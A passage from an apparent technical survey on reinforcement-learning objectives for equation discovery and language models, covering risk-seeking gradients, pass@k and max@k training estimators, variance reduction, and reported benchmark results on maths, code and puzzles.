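| Genetic programming alone, with random restarts | 63.6 |
| Hybrid with risk-seeking gradient | 74.0 |
| Hybrid with standard policy gradient | 74.3 |
| Hybrid with priority queue | 74.9 |

The differences between the three hybrids are within the 95% confidence interval of ±1.5 points. (The risk-seeking version did lead on a small group of rational functions, with 39.3% against 33.3% for the priority queue and 28.0% for the standard gradient.) The choice of objective therefore made almost no difference here, although it had made a large one for the network on its own. This is probably because the hybrid selects the best formulas from genetic programming before training, so even the standard policy gradient learns from a batch with many high-scoring formulas. Without the genetic programming formulas in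 the training batch, recovery fell to 66.3%.

The comparison also weakens the original claim that deep symbolic regression outperforms genetic programming. Petersen and colleagues had reported a recovery rate of 60.1% for genetic programming on the Nguyen set, against 83.6% for their own method. Mundhenk and colleagues' version of genetic programming, with restarts and several other changes, reached 88.7% on a slightly modified set, more than deep symbolic regression did.

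### Later equation discovery

Many later systems kept the top-fraction gradient and applied it to other kinds of expression. *DISCOVER* (Du, Chen and Zhang, 2022) added derivatives to the symbol set to find partial differential equations, which describe how a quantity changes in space and time. It fits the coefficients by sparse regression, a method that drops unnecessary terms, and its reward favours equations that are both short and accurate. From clean data it found Burgers' equation, a simple model of shock waves, with coefficients of −1.001 and 0.102 (the true values are −1 and 0.1). It also recovered the equation from data with 10% noise.

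*Discovering Symbolic Policies with Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses the same gradient to find short formulas that control a machine. *Reinforcement Logic Rule Learning for Temporal Point Processes* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses it to find readable rules about the order of events in medical records. Two other systems keep a pool of the best candidates and refine the candidates' constants after the search. The pool resembles a priority queue, but neither system trains its policy on it. *H-FEX* (2025) finds equations for energy-conserving physical systems, and *Reinforcement Learning Based Symbolic Regression for Load Modeling* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2025) models electricity demand.

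The original research group moved towards combining methods. *A Unified Framework for Deep Symbolic Regression* (Landajuela, Lee and colleagues, 2022) sorts existing approaches into five classes and examines how to integrate them. *Deep Symbolic Optimization* (2025) describes a framework that can include priority-queue training, genetic programming and large-scale pre-training.

*LieDiscover* (2026), a search for symmetries in equations, uses the highest-scoring fraction of samples to train only its critic, the network that estimates how well expressions will score. Its actor, the network that writes the expressions, learns from every valid attempt that made progress, whatever its rank. The paper acknowledges that this selection makes the update a biased estimate of the gradient of its stated objective, the average reward.

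*Deep Variational Inference Symbolic Regression* (Butterworth, Grigorian and DiazDelaO, 2026) drops the risk-seeking objective because the goal is to find more than a single best formula. When data are few and noisy, several formulas may fit about equally well, and a Bayesian method assigns each a probability. The top-fraction gradient would maximise something other than the match between the network's probabilities and the Bayesian ones. The paper therefore replaces it with the ordinary policy gradient and a different reward, while keeping most of deep symbolic regression.

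*Bayesian Symbolic Regression with Entropic Reinforcement Learning* (Boussif, Mahfoud et al., 2026) trains the policy to draw each formula in proportion to its Bayesian probability. On 116 physics formulas, this method scored 0.924 out of 1 for accuracy, compared with 0.873 for deep symbolic regression and 0.893 for PhySO, which adds checks on physical units to deep symbolic regression's learning algorithm. The new method also builds formulas in a different order and uses a different network, so the gain can't be attributed to the objective alone. Two leading rivals, GP-GOMEA and Operon, still scored higher, though Boussif and colleagues say that leading methods often produce formulas with hundreds of constants.

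A good fit does not guarantee the right formula under either kind of objective. When the target formula was ρ/√(1 − v²/c²), the highest-scoring candidate that Boussif and colleagues' method found was ρ/cos(v/c), which is almost identical when v is much smaller than c. *Beyond Error-Based Optimization* (2026) argues against error-based rewards mainly because a flexible formula with the wrong structure can have a low error, and a policy that learns from such scores may converge on it. It replaces the policy gradient with a network that estimates the value of each next step towards a given goal. Wrong formulas that fit well are an especially serious problem for top-fraction training, because they land in the small group of samples from which the policy learns.

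## Training on pass@k when answers are right or wrong

When rewards are only 0 or 1, top-fraction training stops improving the model on a prompt once its success rate there reaches ε, but pass@k has no such cutoff. In 2025 several groups published methods for training language models on pass@k. Most of these methods estimate the same gradient with different-looking formulas, and differ mainly in how they control noise.

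### The gradient

The chain rule gives the gradient of a single prompt's pass@k, 1 − (1 − p)^k:

∇pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) · ∇p

Here ∇p is the pass@1 gradient, and the factor in front of it is the prompt weight, the number by which an objective multiplies a prompt's pass@1 gradient. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, point out that (1 − p)^(k−1) is the probability that k − 1 samples all fail. The weight includes this probability because a correct sample changes the result of k attempts only when the other k − 1 are wrong.

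| Success probability (p) | Weight at k = 4 | Weight at k = 8 | Weight at k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.88 | 7.46 | 23.4 |
| 0.10 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 1.22 |
| 0.25 | 1.69 | 1.07 | 0.004 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.06 | below 0.001 |

Pass@1 gives every prompt a weight of 1. Increasing k can lower the weight of a hard prompt. At p = 0.1, the weight falls from 3.83 at k = 8 to 1.22 at k = 32, because at least one of 32 attempts succeeds 97% of the time. For a given p, the weight is highest when k is about 1/p. If a developer trains with k = 32 but users draw eight samples, much of the training effort goes to prompts that eight attempts will still rarely solve.

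In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mahdavi, Li and colleagues (2025) derive an objective with the same emphasis on hard prompts. They relate it to focal loss, a supervised learning loss that gives less weight to examples the model already classifies confidently.

### Estimating the gradient from a batch

Nobody knows p exactly during training, so the weight has to come from the samples. The methods below build on the standard pass@k estimate from the crossover measurements, written here as ρ for a prompt with c correct samples out of n:

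ρ(n, c, k) = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Walder and Karkhanis prove that this estimate is unbiased by treating each group of k samples in the batch as k independent attempts at the problem.

They also prove that no unbiased estimate exists when n is smaller than k. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* gives 8 and 16 as typical numbers of samples per problem in RLVR. With so few samples, a developer whose users draw 256 can't train on an unbiased estimate of pass@256 and has to hope that training with a smaller k carries over.

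For the gradient, Walder and Karkhanis multiply each sample's ∇ log π(y | x) by a weight:

- correct sample: k/n
- wrong sample: (k/n) · ρ(n − 1, c, k − 1)

Wrong samples receive some reward because pass@k scores a group, and every member of a successful group shares the credit. Any group with a correct sample succeeds, so a wrong sample shares the credit whenever at least one of the other k − 1 samples in its group is correct. The fraction of a wrong sample's groups that succeed is ρ(n − 1, c, k − 1).

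With eight samples and k = 4, every correct sample has a weight of 4/8 = 0.5. If one sample is correct, a wrong sample has C(7, 3) = 35 possible sets of companions. Of these, C(6, 3) = 20 contain no success, so the wrong sample's weight is 0.5 × 15/35 = 0.214. The other rows follow in the same way:

| Correct samples out of 8 | Weight of a correct sample | Weight of a wrong sample | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
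| 1 | 0.5 | 0.214 | 0.286 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.357 | 0.143 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.443 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.486 | 0.014 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The gap determines how strongly training favours correct answers over wrong ones. In ordinary pass@1 training, the gap is 1/8 = 0.125 however many samples are correct. Training on pass@4 therefore favours correct answers more strongly than pass@1 training when one or two samples are correct, and less strongly when three or more are. With six correct, any four samples must include a success, so the batch does not favour correct answers at all. The true gradient at p = 0.75 is small but not zero. Batches with fewer successes contribute this gradient, so the average over many batches is still correct.

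Walder and Karkhanis say that crediting wrong samples encourages exploration. *RSPO* treats it as a defect called "hitchhiking", in which a poor response is reinforced because it shares a group with a good one. In expectation neither effect is present, because the weights average to the exact pass@k gradient, which never favours a wrong answer. In a single batch, however, hitchhiking does occur and adds noise. When six of eight samples are correct, the update pushes all eight up equally, including the two wrong ones. *RSPO* removes the problem by using the probability that a given response is the best of k.

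### Controlling the noise

Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, treat the whole batch as one group, so k equals n. The simplest update multiplies the group's reward by the sum of all the samples' gradients, and its variance grows in proportion to k. When training on the average reward, the variance shrinks as the number of samples grows. To reduce the noise, Tang and colleagues subtract the reward that the group would have earned without the sample in question:

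advantage of sample i = best reward of all k − best reward of the other k − 1

With right-or-wrong rewards, a sample's credit is 1 if it is the only correct sample in its group and 0 otherwise. If two samples are correct, removing either one leaves the group successful, so neither gets credit. The estimate is unbiased but often zero, because only a group with exactly one correct sample gives any credit. In a group of eight, the chance of exactly one success is 39% if each sample has a 1/8 chance of being correct, and only 3% if each has a 1/2 chance.

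They also test a version that subtracts the batch's average advantage. This lowers the variance further but adds some bias. The bias is mild because the update is then an unbiased estimate of the gradient of pass@(k − 1).

Walder and Karkhanis extend the same subtraction to any k up to n and average it over all the groups in the batch. With eight samples and k = 4, there are 70 overlapping groups instead of one. A correct sample's weight becomes k/n times the chance that k − 1 of the other samples, picked at random, are all wrong. A wrong sample's weight becomes zero, which eliminates hitchhiking. In the eight-sample example, the batch gives a signal when it has one to five successes. As k approaches n, there are fewer groups to average over, so the noise increases again. In a toy problem, this version had the lowest variance of the three that Walder and Karkhanis compared.

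Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, started from GRPO instead (they are not the team behind Codex-S). Their first version splits a prompt's samples into separate groups of k and gives every member its group's advantage. Splitting 32 samples into groups of four yields only eight groups, so the estimate is noisy. Their second version draws 32 random, overlapping groups from the same 32 samples. It came close to the pass@k of the first version with 128 samples, at a quarter of the sampling cost. The random draw adds noise of its own, though, and performance fluctuated sharply around step 400. Their third version averages over all possible groups with a formula. Writing ρ for ρ(n, c, k) and σ for √(ρ(1 − ρ)), the advantages are

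- correct sample: (1 − ρ) / σ
- wrong sample: [1 − ρ − C(n − c − 1, k − 1) / C(n − 1, k − 1)] / σ

This removes the noise from drawing groups, but not the noise from sampling the policy. Dividing by σ, as GRPO does, also makes the update a biased estimate of the pass@k gradient.

### One family of updates

Thrampoulidis and colleagues show how these methods are related. They multiply a sample's ordinary reward or advantage by an estimate of the chance that k − 1 samples all fail, computed from the other samples in the batch. With the plain 0-or-1 reward, this gives exactly the same weights as Walder and Karkhanis's subtraction and, when k = n, the same weights as Tang and colleagues' method. With an advantage that uses a leave-one-out baseline (the average reward of the other samples), it also gives wrong samples a small negative weight, which lowers the variance and keeps the estimate unbiased.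 Mahdavi and colleagues had used a biased version of the same reweighting.

For eight samples and k = 4, the weights of a correct and a wrong sample are:

| Method | 1 correct | 2 correct | 6 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1, leave-one-out baseline | 0.125 and −0.018 | 0.107 and −0.036 | 0.036 and −0.107 |
| Walder and Karkhanis, after subtraction | 0.500 and 0 | 0.286 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Thrampoulidis and colleagues, unbiased version | 0.500 and −0.041 | 0.245 and −0.041 | 0 and 0 |
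| Chen and colleagues, third version | 1.000 and −0.143 | 0.522 and −0.174 | 0 and 0 |

The last row is on a different scale because of the division by σ, so only its pattern is comparable with the others.

Chen and colleagues chose their advantages directly, a practice known as advantage shaping. Thrampoulidis and colleagues worked backwards from those advantages to the objective they imply. When n is much larger than k, the method maximises

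(2/k) · arcsin(√pass@k)

With k = 1 this is the arcsine curve of GRPO. Conversely, a developer can choose any smooth function F(p) to maximise and use F′(p̂) · (r − p̂) as the advantage of a sample with reward r, where p̂ is the share of correct samples in the batch. The slope F′ is then the prompt weight.

The arcsine formula also shows how Chen and colleagues' method differs from GRPO. At k = 4, the method multiplies GRPO's gradient by 0.50 when p = 0.01, by 0.26 when p = 0.5 and by 0.03 when p = 0.9. It therefore greatly reduces the weight on easy prompts without increasing the weight on hard ones. On the hardest prompts the multiplier is close to 1/√k, so a larger k makes every update smaller. This fits Chen and colleagues' results on maze puzzles, where training reached a high reward with k = 4, 8 and 16, but more slowly as k grew. With a higher learning rate, k = 8 became faster than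 k = 4.

### Results on maths and code

Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on the 12,000 training problems of the MATH benchmark, with 16 samples per problem. The table gives accuracy on the test problems in percent, averaged over three runs. Each row is a model trained for one value of k:

| Model and training k | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@4 | pass@8 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
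| Gemma 2, k = 1 | 22.2 | 25.4 | 30.7 | 37.1 | 42.6 |
| Gemma 2, k = 2 | 21.5 | 28.6 | 32.9 | 39.6 | 45.3 |
| Gemma 2, k = 4 | 21.3 | 27.2 | 34.9 | 41.7 | 47.1 |
| Gemma 2, k = 8 | 20.7 | 26.8 | 33.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.1, k = 1 | 51.2 | 51.8 | 53.7 | 55.4 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3.1, k = 2 | 49.7 | 53.5 | 55.5 | 57.2 | 58.7 |
| Llama 3.1, k = 4 | 49.2 | 52.2 | 57.8 | 58.5 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.1, k = 8 | 48.6 | 52.1 | 56.3 | 59.0 | 61.9 |

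In each of the first four columns, both models score best when trained with that column's k. Training with k = 8 instead of k = 1 raised pass@16 by 5.8 points for Gemma and 5.1 for Llama, and lowered pass@1 by 1.6 and 2.5 points. The standard errors are between 0.5 and 0.9 points, so the small differences mean little. The noise is visible in the row for Llama trained with k = 1, where going from one attempt to two adds 0.7 points but going from two to four adds 1.9. For a fixed model, each extra attempt can add no more than the one before, so the true increase from two to four is at most twice the increase from one to two.

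The method of Tang and colleagues, with k = n = 16, should have had an advantage in the pass@16 column because it trains for that number of attempts. It reached 44.8% for Gemma and 58.6% for Llama, which beats ordinary training but is more than three points below Walder and Karkhanis's method with k = 8. Their method trains for 8 attempts instead of 16, but it estimates its objective with less noise. An entropy bonus, with its coefficient tuned for each model and benchmark, reached 44.0% and 58.2%.

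Tang and colleagues found much larger effects on competitive programming. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on CodeContests with k = 8. Compared with ordinary training, pass@k training lowered pass@1 on the test set from 26.2% to 20.6%, but raised pass@10 from 35.1% to 41.7% and pass@100 from 39.8% to 51.8%. The benefit extended to many more attempts than the eight used in training, and it also appeared on a second set of programming problems. When they combined the slightly biased version with PPO, pass@100 reached 56.3%, compared with 41.1% for ordinary PPO, and pass@1 was only 2.3 points lower.

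Some of this advantage may come from pass@k training changing the model less. Its signal is sparse, and Tang and colleagues observe that it leaves the policy closer to the starting model after the same number of steps. Stopping ordinary training earlier could have a similar effect, since pass@8 fell as that training went on. But a smaller change to the model can't explain the whole advantage, because pass@8 rose during pass@k training.

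Pass@k training needs problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for the model. On MATH, the 70B model already solved about 90% of the training problems within four attempts, and pass@k training had no clear advantage. On CodeContests, an 8B model solved few problems more than once, and the objectives again differed less. For the 8B model on MATH, pass@k training slightly improved pass@4 on the training problems, mostly the harder ones, but ordinary training did about as well on the test problems.

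### Gains, diversity and entropy on puzzles

Chen and colleagues tested their method mainly on Enigmata, a collection of logic and number puzzles. For Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary RLVR reached 12.9% on pass@1 and 21.3% on pass@k. Training on pass@k instead reached 17.9% and 29.8%, so it improved the single-attempt score too. Most of the gain came from two of the seven puzzle types. Pass@k rose from 5.7% to 39.7% on cryptography puzzles and from 28.0% to 63.0% on arithmetic, but by about six points or less on each of the others.

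The gain nearly vanished in a larger model. Qwen2.5-32B scored 45.2% and 56.0% after ordinary training, and 44.5% and 57.4% after pass@k training. A model that learns the puzzles well under the ordinary objective apparently has less to gain. (Following pass@k training with a period of ordinary training helped both sizes.)

The paper also compares how varied the models' outputs were. On maze puzzles, the variety of wrong answers stayed flat during ordinary training but rose during pass@k training. On the Enigmata puzzles, ordinary training reduced the policy's entropy to a low level. Pass@k training kept it higher, and it began to rise at about step 200.

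A likely cause of this is the lower weight on easy prompts, which means training does less to sharpen answers the policy already gets right. Chen and colleagues instead argue that a smart policy would make its k candidates differ. That explanation is less likely, because the policy draws every candidate independently and pass@k on a single prompt does not reward variety.

Their own experiments support this second explanation. They tried several advantage curves and found that the training reward kept rising when the advantages faded gradually to zero as accuracy on a prompt increased. Without that fade, learning stalled. Cutting off only the easiest prompts delayed the stall but did not prevent it. To test whether rewarding wrong answers is useful in itself, they randomly flipped the reward of 10%, 30% or 50% of wrong samples. Both pass@1 and pass@k got worse as more rewards were flipped.

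Chen and colleagues measure the training effort on a prompt by adding up the absolute advantages in its batch. Under GRPO, this total peaks when half the samples are correct. They report a peak at 25% accuracy under pass@8 training, but with their 32 samples the formula gives a peak at 25% for k = 4 and 12.5% for k = 8. When they moved the peak to one correct sample in 32, pass@k improved faster early on and pass@1 improved more slowly.

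Mixing GRPO's advantages with pass@k advantages worked better than using pass@k advantages alone. The mixture relies on GRPO's advantages when few samples are correct and on the pass@k advantages when many are. This suits a method meant to favour hard prompts, because GRPO's advantages are larger than the pass@k advantages on hard prompts, and the pass@k advantages shrink on easy ones.

### Whether pass@k adds anything to pass@1

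Yu argues against pass@k as an objective partly on the basis of its gradient formula. On any one prompt, the pass@k gradient is just the pass@1 gradient multiplied by the prompt weight, so training on pass@k adds no new direction of search. When p is close to 1, the weight is close to zero, so learning nearly stops. When p is close to 0, the weight is close to k, but most batches contain no success for it to multiply.

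The point about direction holds for one prompt but not for training on many. All prompts share the same weights, and an update adds up their gradients. Multiplying the gradients by different amounts can change the direction of the sum, and can even reverse it. Take the earlier policy that chooses between strategy A, which solves 80% of prompts, and strategy B, which solves the other 20%. Suppose it uses A 80% of the time. Each unit of probability shifted from B to A changes the two averages at these rates:

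pass@1: 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6

pass@8: 0.8 × 0.0001 − 0.2 × 1.68 = −0.34

The prompt weight is 0.0001 at p = 0.8 and 1.68 at p = 0.2. Ordinary training moves this policy further towards A, and pass@8 training moves it back towards B.

The strongest evidence that this matters in practice comes from Walder and Karkhanis's experiment on the easy public tasks of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples. They tracked the share of training tasks that the model solved at least once during the whole run, and trained until that share stopped rising:

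| Model and training k | Training tasks ever solved (%) | Test pass@1 (%) | Test pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, k = 1 | 12.0 | 2.0 | 8.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, k = 8 | 84.1 | 26.7 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, k = 1 | 22.0 | 3.3 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, k = 8 | 88.9 | 29.7 | 43.1 |

Pass@k training raised pass@1 more than eightfold, which it should not have done if it only rescaled the ordinary signal. The most likely explanation is that the model learned more from the tasks it rarely solved, and that this helped it with tasks it had not yet solved. The method of computing the gradient also mattered. With Tang and colleagues' method and k = n = 16, Gemma solved only 22% of the training tasks and Llama only 36%.

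### Problems with almost no successes

The other half of Yu's objection is harder to answer, because none of the methods above gets a signal from a batch without a success. The first success on a prompt has to come from luck or from what the model learns on other prompts.

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested pass@k training, using Walder and Karkhanis's weights, on maths problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts. With larger values of k, fewer of these problems became solvable within eight attempts, and the average reward was lower. Entropy bonuses did not help either.

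The untrained model could solve the "hard" problems, but very rarely. In fresh samples, it succeeded 0.57% of the time, or about once in 175 attempts. At that rate, fewer than one in twenty batches of eight samples contains a success. Ordinary training on the hard problems alone still raised pass@1 to 13.6% and pass@16 from 7.4% to 32.9%, so the model could learn something from its rare successes.

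The experiment is also a less decisive test of the objective than it appears. Qu and colleagues used eight samples per prompt and took the raw weights, in which wrong samples share the credit, as rewards for standard reinforcement learning with GRPO, which subtracts the batch average. When only one of the eight samples is right, the gap between the right and wrong weights is 0.286 at k = 4. At k = 8 every sample has the same weight, so subtracting the average leaves no signal. Walder and Karkhanis's own subtraction would have kept the full credit for that success. Some of the harm from a large k may therefore come from how Qu and colleagues computed the update, though a better estimate would still have given no signal in batches without a success.

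Mixing in easier problems lowered the success rate on hard ones. With 256 easy problems added to 256 hard ones, pass@1 on the hard set fell from 13.6% to 8.2%, and with 1,000 easy problems it fell to 2.2%. Qu and colleagues attribute this to "ray interference", in which progress on problems the model can already solve holds back progress on the rest. Training on pass@k is meant to correct this imbalance by giving extra weight to successes on hard problems, but the weighting has no effect on a problem if none of the model's samples solve it.

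Their remedy gives the model part of the answer. For each hard problem, they find the shortest opening of a human-written solution from which the model succeeds at least once. If none works, they use a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. Half of the training prompts include this opening, with an instruction to continue from it, and the other half are the original problems. The model never trains to imitate the human text itself. When tested without any help, it scored as follows on the hard problems:

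| Training problems | pass@1 without guidance (%) | pass@1 with guidance (%) | pass@16 without guidance (%) | pass@16 with guidance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard only | 13.6 | 15.5 | 32.9 | 42.5 |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2 | 14.3 | 23.8 | 38.9 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 14.0 | 25.1 | 36.4 |

Training the model to imitate the complete human solutions instead left pass@1 at 2.0%. Qu and colleagues suggest that training with guidance also helps the model when it has none, because the model often goes back over the given steps while it reasons and so learns to continue from points it could have reached unaided. When they told it not to repeat or refer to the given steps, it solved more problems with guidance but fewer without it. The method needs a written solution to each hard problem, so it can't provide a first success on a problem that nobody has solved.

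## Training for the highest score when rewards are graded

A model trained on pass@k learns nothing from a batch in which every answer is wrong, but a graded reward can still rank the failures. If one of eight failing programs passes seven out of ten tests and the others pass two, training can favour the better one. Max@k, the expected highest reward among k samples, uses these differences.

### Estimating the expected best score

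With n samples for a prompt, a developer can estimate max@k by averaging the best score over every possible group of k. There is no need to list the groups. Walder and Karkhanis sort the rewards from lowest to highest, r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ rₙ, and compute

max@k ≈ Σ rᵢ · C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k)

The sample with the i-th lowest reward is the best in a group of k when the other k − 1 members all come from the i − 1 samples below it. There are C(i − 1, k − 1) such groups.

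Suppose four programs pass 20%, 40%, 50% and 90% of their tests, and k is 2. There are six pairs. The 0.9 program is the best in three of them, the 0.5 program in two and the 0.4 program in one, so

max@2 ≈ (3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.4) / 6 = 0.68

The average reward is 0.50. At k = 1 all four rewards have the same weight, and at k = 4 only the highest counts.

Max@k with graded rewards also differs more from ordinary training than pass@k does. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses training with a penalty for drifting from the base model. With right-or-wrong rewards, optimising pass@k is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty whose strength depends on the prompt. With graded rewards, the effective strength also varies with each sample's reward, so a developer can't reproduce max@k exactly just by adjusting the penalty for each prompt.

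### Credit for raising the best score

Walder and Karkhanis's subtraction for pass@k carries over to graded rewards: a sample's credit is the amount by which it raises the best score of its group. In the pair with rewards 0.9 and 0.5, the first program raises the best score by 0.4 and the second raises it by nothing. Adding up these amounts over the pairs and dividing by six gives

- 0.9 program: (0.7 + 0.5 + 0.4) / 6 = 0.267
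- 0.5 program: (0.3 + 0.1) / 6 = 0.067
- 0.4 program: 0.2 / 6 = 0.033
- 0.2 program: 0

Nearly three quarters of the credit goes to one program, so the update depends heavily on which sample happened to score highest, and also on the runner-up's score. At k = 4 there is only one group, and the 0.9 program gets all the credit, 0.4, which is its lead over the 0.5 program. If the runner-up had scored 0.85, the same program would have received only 0.05.

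Some of the difficulty comes from the objective itself. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) proves that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, learning a near-optimal policy for the best of k attempts can take about k times as many samples as learning one for the average reward. A small chance of a large reward affects the best of k attempts much more than the average, so the learner has to estimate that chance more precisely.

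### A reward with a cliff

In Walder and Karkhanis's earlier toy problem, the policy chooses the centre of a bell curve, and the reward rises as the sampled value approaches 1, then drops sharply beyond it. Real tasks have similar drops. For example, each shortcut may make a program faster until one breaks it.

With their standard deviation of 0.1, solving the problem numerically for k = 1 and k = 8 gives:

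| | Best policy for k = 1 | Best policy for k = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the curve | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Samples past the cliff | 8% | 38% |
| Average reward | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Expected best of 8 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

With eight samples, the policy can lose more than a third of them to bring the others closer to 1 and still raise the expected best score. In this case, the expected best of eight rises by only about 0.03, while the average falls by 0.14.

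This policy has to fix its level of risk before it sees any results. If the attempts run one after another, an agent can wait until it has a good score before taking risks. A small example from Poiani and colleagues has a safe action and a risky one. Suppose the safe action scores 0.5 nine times in ten, the risky one scores 1 a quarter of the time, and both otherwise score 0. With two attempts planned in advance, the best plan is one of each, and the expected best score is 0.5875. An agent that tries the safe action first, then gambles if it worked and repeats it if it didn't, expects 0.6075. In other problems that they construct, adapting raises the expected best score by about a quarter when there are many attempts. To adapt, the agent needs only its best score so far and the reward it has already earned in the current attempt, not a full record of its earlier attempts.

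### Partial credit for programs

In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) applied max@k to code, using the share of tests passed as the reward. They trained a 7B Qwen coding model on 2,490 CodeContests problems, sampling eight programs per problem.

Bagirov and colleagues first compared graded and right-or-wrong rewards under ordinary GRPO. The graded reward raised pass@1 on CodeContests from 21.1% to 25.7% and lowered pass@128 from 54.1% to 51.6%. The right-or-wrong reward cut pass@1 to 9.2% and pass@128 to 22.7%. Their conclusion that graded rewards are crucial is too strong as a general claim, since many RLVR runs with right-or-wrong rewards improve pass@1, and a collapse this severe is probably partly due to the particular set-up.

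Their main technical contribution concerns reused samples. To save compute, training programs often make several updates from one batch. After the first update, the samples no longer come from the current policy, and an exact method has to multiply each sample's contribution by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Max@k scores whole groups, so each group needs the product of its k ratios, and summing these products over all the groups takes too long. Bagirov and colleagues write each ratio as 1 + δ, assume that every δ is small, and replace the product with

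1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₖ

For two samples with ratios of 1.10 and 0.95, the exact product is 1.045 and the approximation is 1.05. The approximation is less accurate for larger groups. For eight ratios of 1.1, the exact product is 2.14 and the approximation is 1.8.

The table shows max@128, the expected best share of tests passed in 128 attempts, on held-out CodeContests problems and four other benchmarks:

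| Method | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | LiveBench | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.710 | 0.598 | 0.241 | 0.226 | 0.619 |
| Walder and Karkhanis's credit | 0.647 | 0.530 | 0.227 | 0.200 | 0.484 |
| Max@k with GRPO's normalisation | 0.693 | 0.579 | 0.280 | 0.229 | 0.673 |
| Max@k with off-policy correction | 0.718 | 0.616 | 0.278 | 0.255 | 0.710 |

The corrected method beats every other max@k method by a statistically significant margin on all the benchmarks except LiveBench. Its largest lead over the next best method is 3.7 points, on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. Its gain over the untrained model is larger there, but some of that gain may come from learning the input format, which Bagirov and colleagues had changed from the original. The untrained model passed only 7% of the MBPP tests in a single attempt, which is very low for easy problems.

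On CodeContests and LiveCodeBench, this model's gain over its untrained version is less than two points with 128 attempts. The comparison with ordinary training, which appears only in an appendix, is also close. GRPO with the same graded reward and three updates per batch reached 0.701 on CodeContests and 0.608 on LiveCodeBench. With four passes through the data instead of one, it reached 0.627 on LiveCodeBench, more than the corrected max@k method reached in one pass. On CodeContests, the corrected method's average reward for a single attempt was 0.370, about three points below the 0.401 from ordinary training.

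The share of tests passed is also only a proxy for what users need, since a program that passes 90% of its tests is usually still wrong. When only fully correct programs were counted, the corrected method raised pass@128 from 54.1% to 55.3% on CodeContests and from 51.0% to 52.4% on LiveCodeBench.

### Centring the credit

Training with Walder and Karkhanis's credit gave worse results than no training on all five benchmarks at 128 samples. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) identify a likely reason in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*. A sample can't lower the best score in its group, so its credit is never negative. Every batch therefore pushes the probability of some samples up and of none down. This excess cancels over many batches, so the gradient estimate is unbiased, but it adds noise to each batch, as a baseline that is too low does in ordinary training.

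Subtracting the average credit of the other samples would seem to solve this, but it biases the gradient, because each sample affects the others' credit by competing with them. Takashiro and colleagues' "Leave-Two-Out" baseline recomputes the credit of every other sample with the sample in question removed from the competition. The resulting weight has a simple form:

(k/n) × (average best score of groups with the sample − average best score of groups without it)

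For the 0.5 program, the three pairs that include it have best scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.633. The three pairs without it average 0.733. Its weight is half the difference, or −0.05. The weights for all four programs, with ordinary training for comparison, are:

| Reward | Average reward, leave-one-out baseline | Max@2, before centring | Max@2, after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.133 | +0.267 | +0.217 |
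| 0.5 | 0 | +0.067 | −0.050 |
| 0.4 | −0.033 | +0.033 | −0.083 |
| 0.2 | −0.100 | 0 | −0.083 |

The centred weights add up to zero in every batch. The method works only when k is smaller than the number of samples. It reduces noise most when k is moderate, because a large k leaves few groups for the baseline.

Takashiro and colleagues trained a 3B Llama model and a 7B Qwen maths model with k = 2. By the end of training, centring cut an estimate of the Llama model's gradient variance by 77.4%. Centring also improved average pass@256 on five maths benchmarks by 2.4% for Llama and 5.2% for Qwen, compared with Walder and Karkhanis's method. These were right-or-wrong tasks, so they don't test the method on graded rewards.

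In Bagirov and colleagues' results, the version with GRPO's normalisation beat the uncentred credit on all five coding benchmarks at 128 samples, by 3 to 19 points. Takashiro and colleagues show that this version has the same centred weights, apart from an overall scale that varies from batch to batch. The two versions have the same objective, so a developer whose max@k training fails has reason to check the baseline before giving up on the objective.

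### Training for a selector that makes mistakes

When a learned verifier chooses the sample, its scores only approximate the true reward. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, built this into the objective. If r is the selector's score and R the true reward, they maximise

J = E[R(x, y*)], where y* is the sample with the highest r among n

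Their update raises the probability of a selected answer whose true reward is above average for selected answers, and lowers the probability of answers that the selector scores higher than this one. Both changes reverse when the selected answer's true reward is below average. Suppose the selected answer is a plain correct solution that the selector scores 0.7, and the selector would score a fluent wrong solution 0.8 and a clumsy wrong one 0.2. The second part of the update lowers the probability of the fluent wrong solution, which would be selected over the correct one, but does not lower the probability of the clumsy one.

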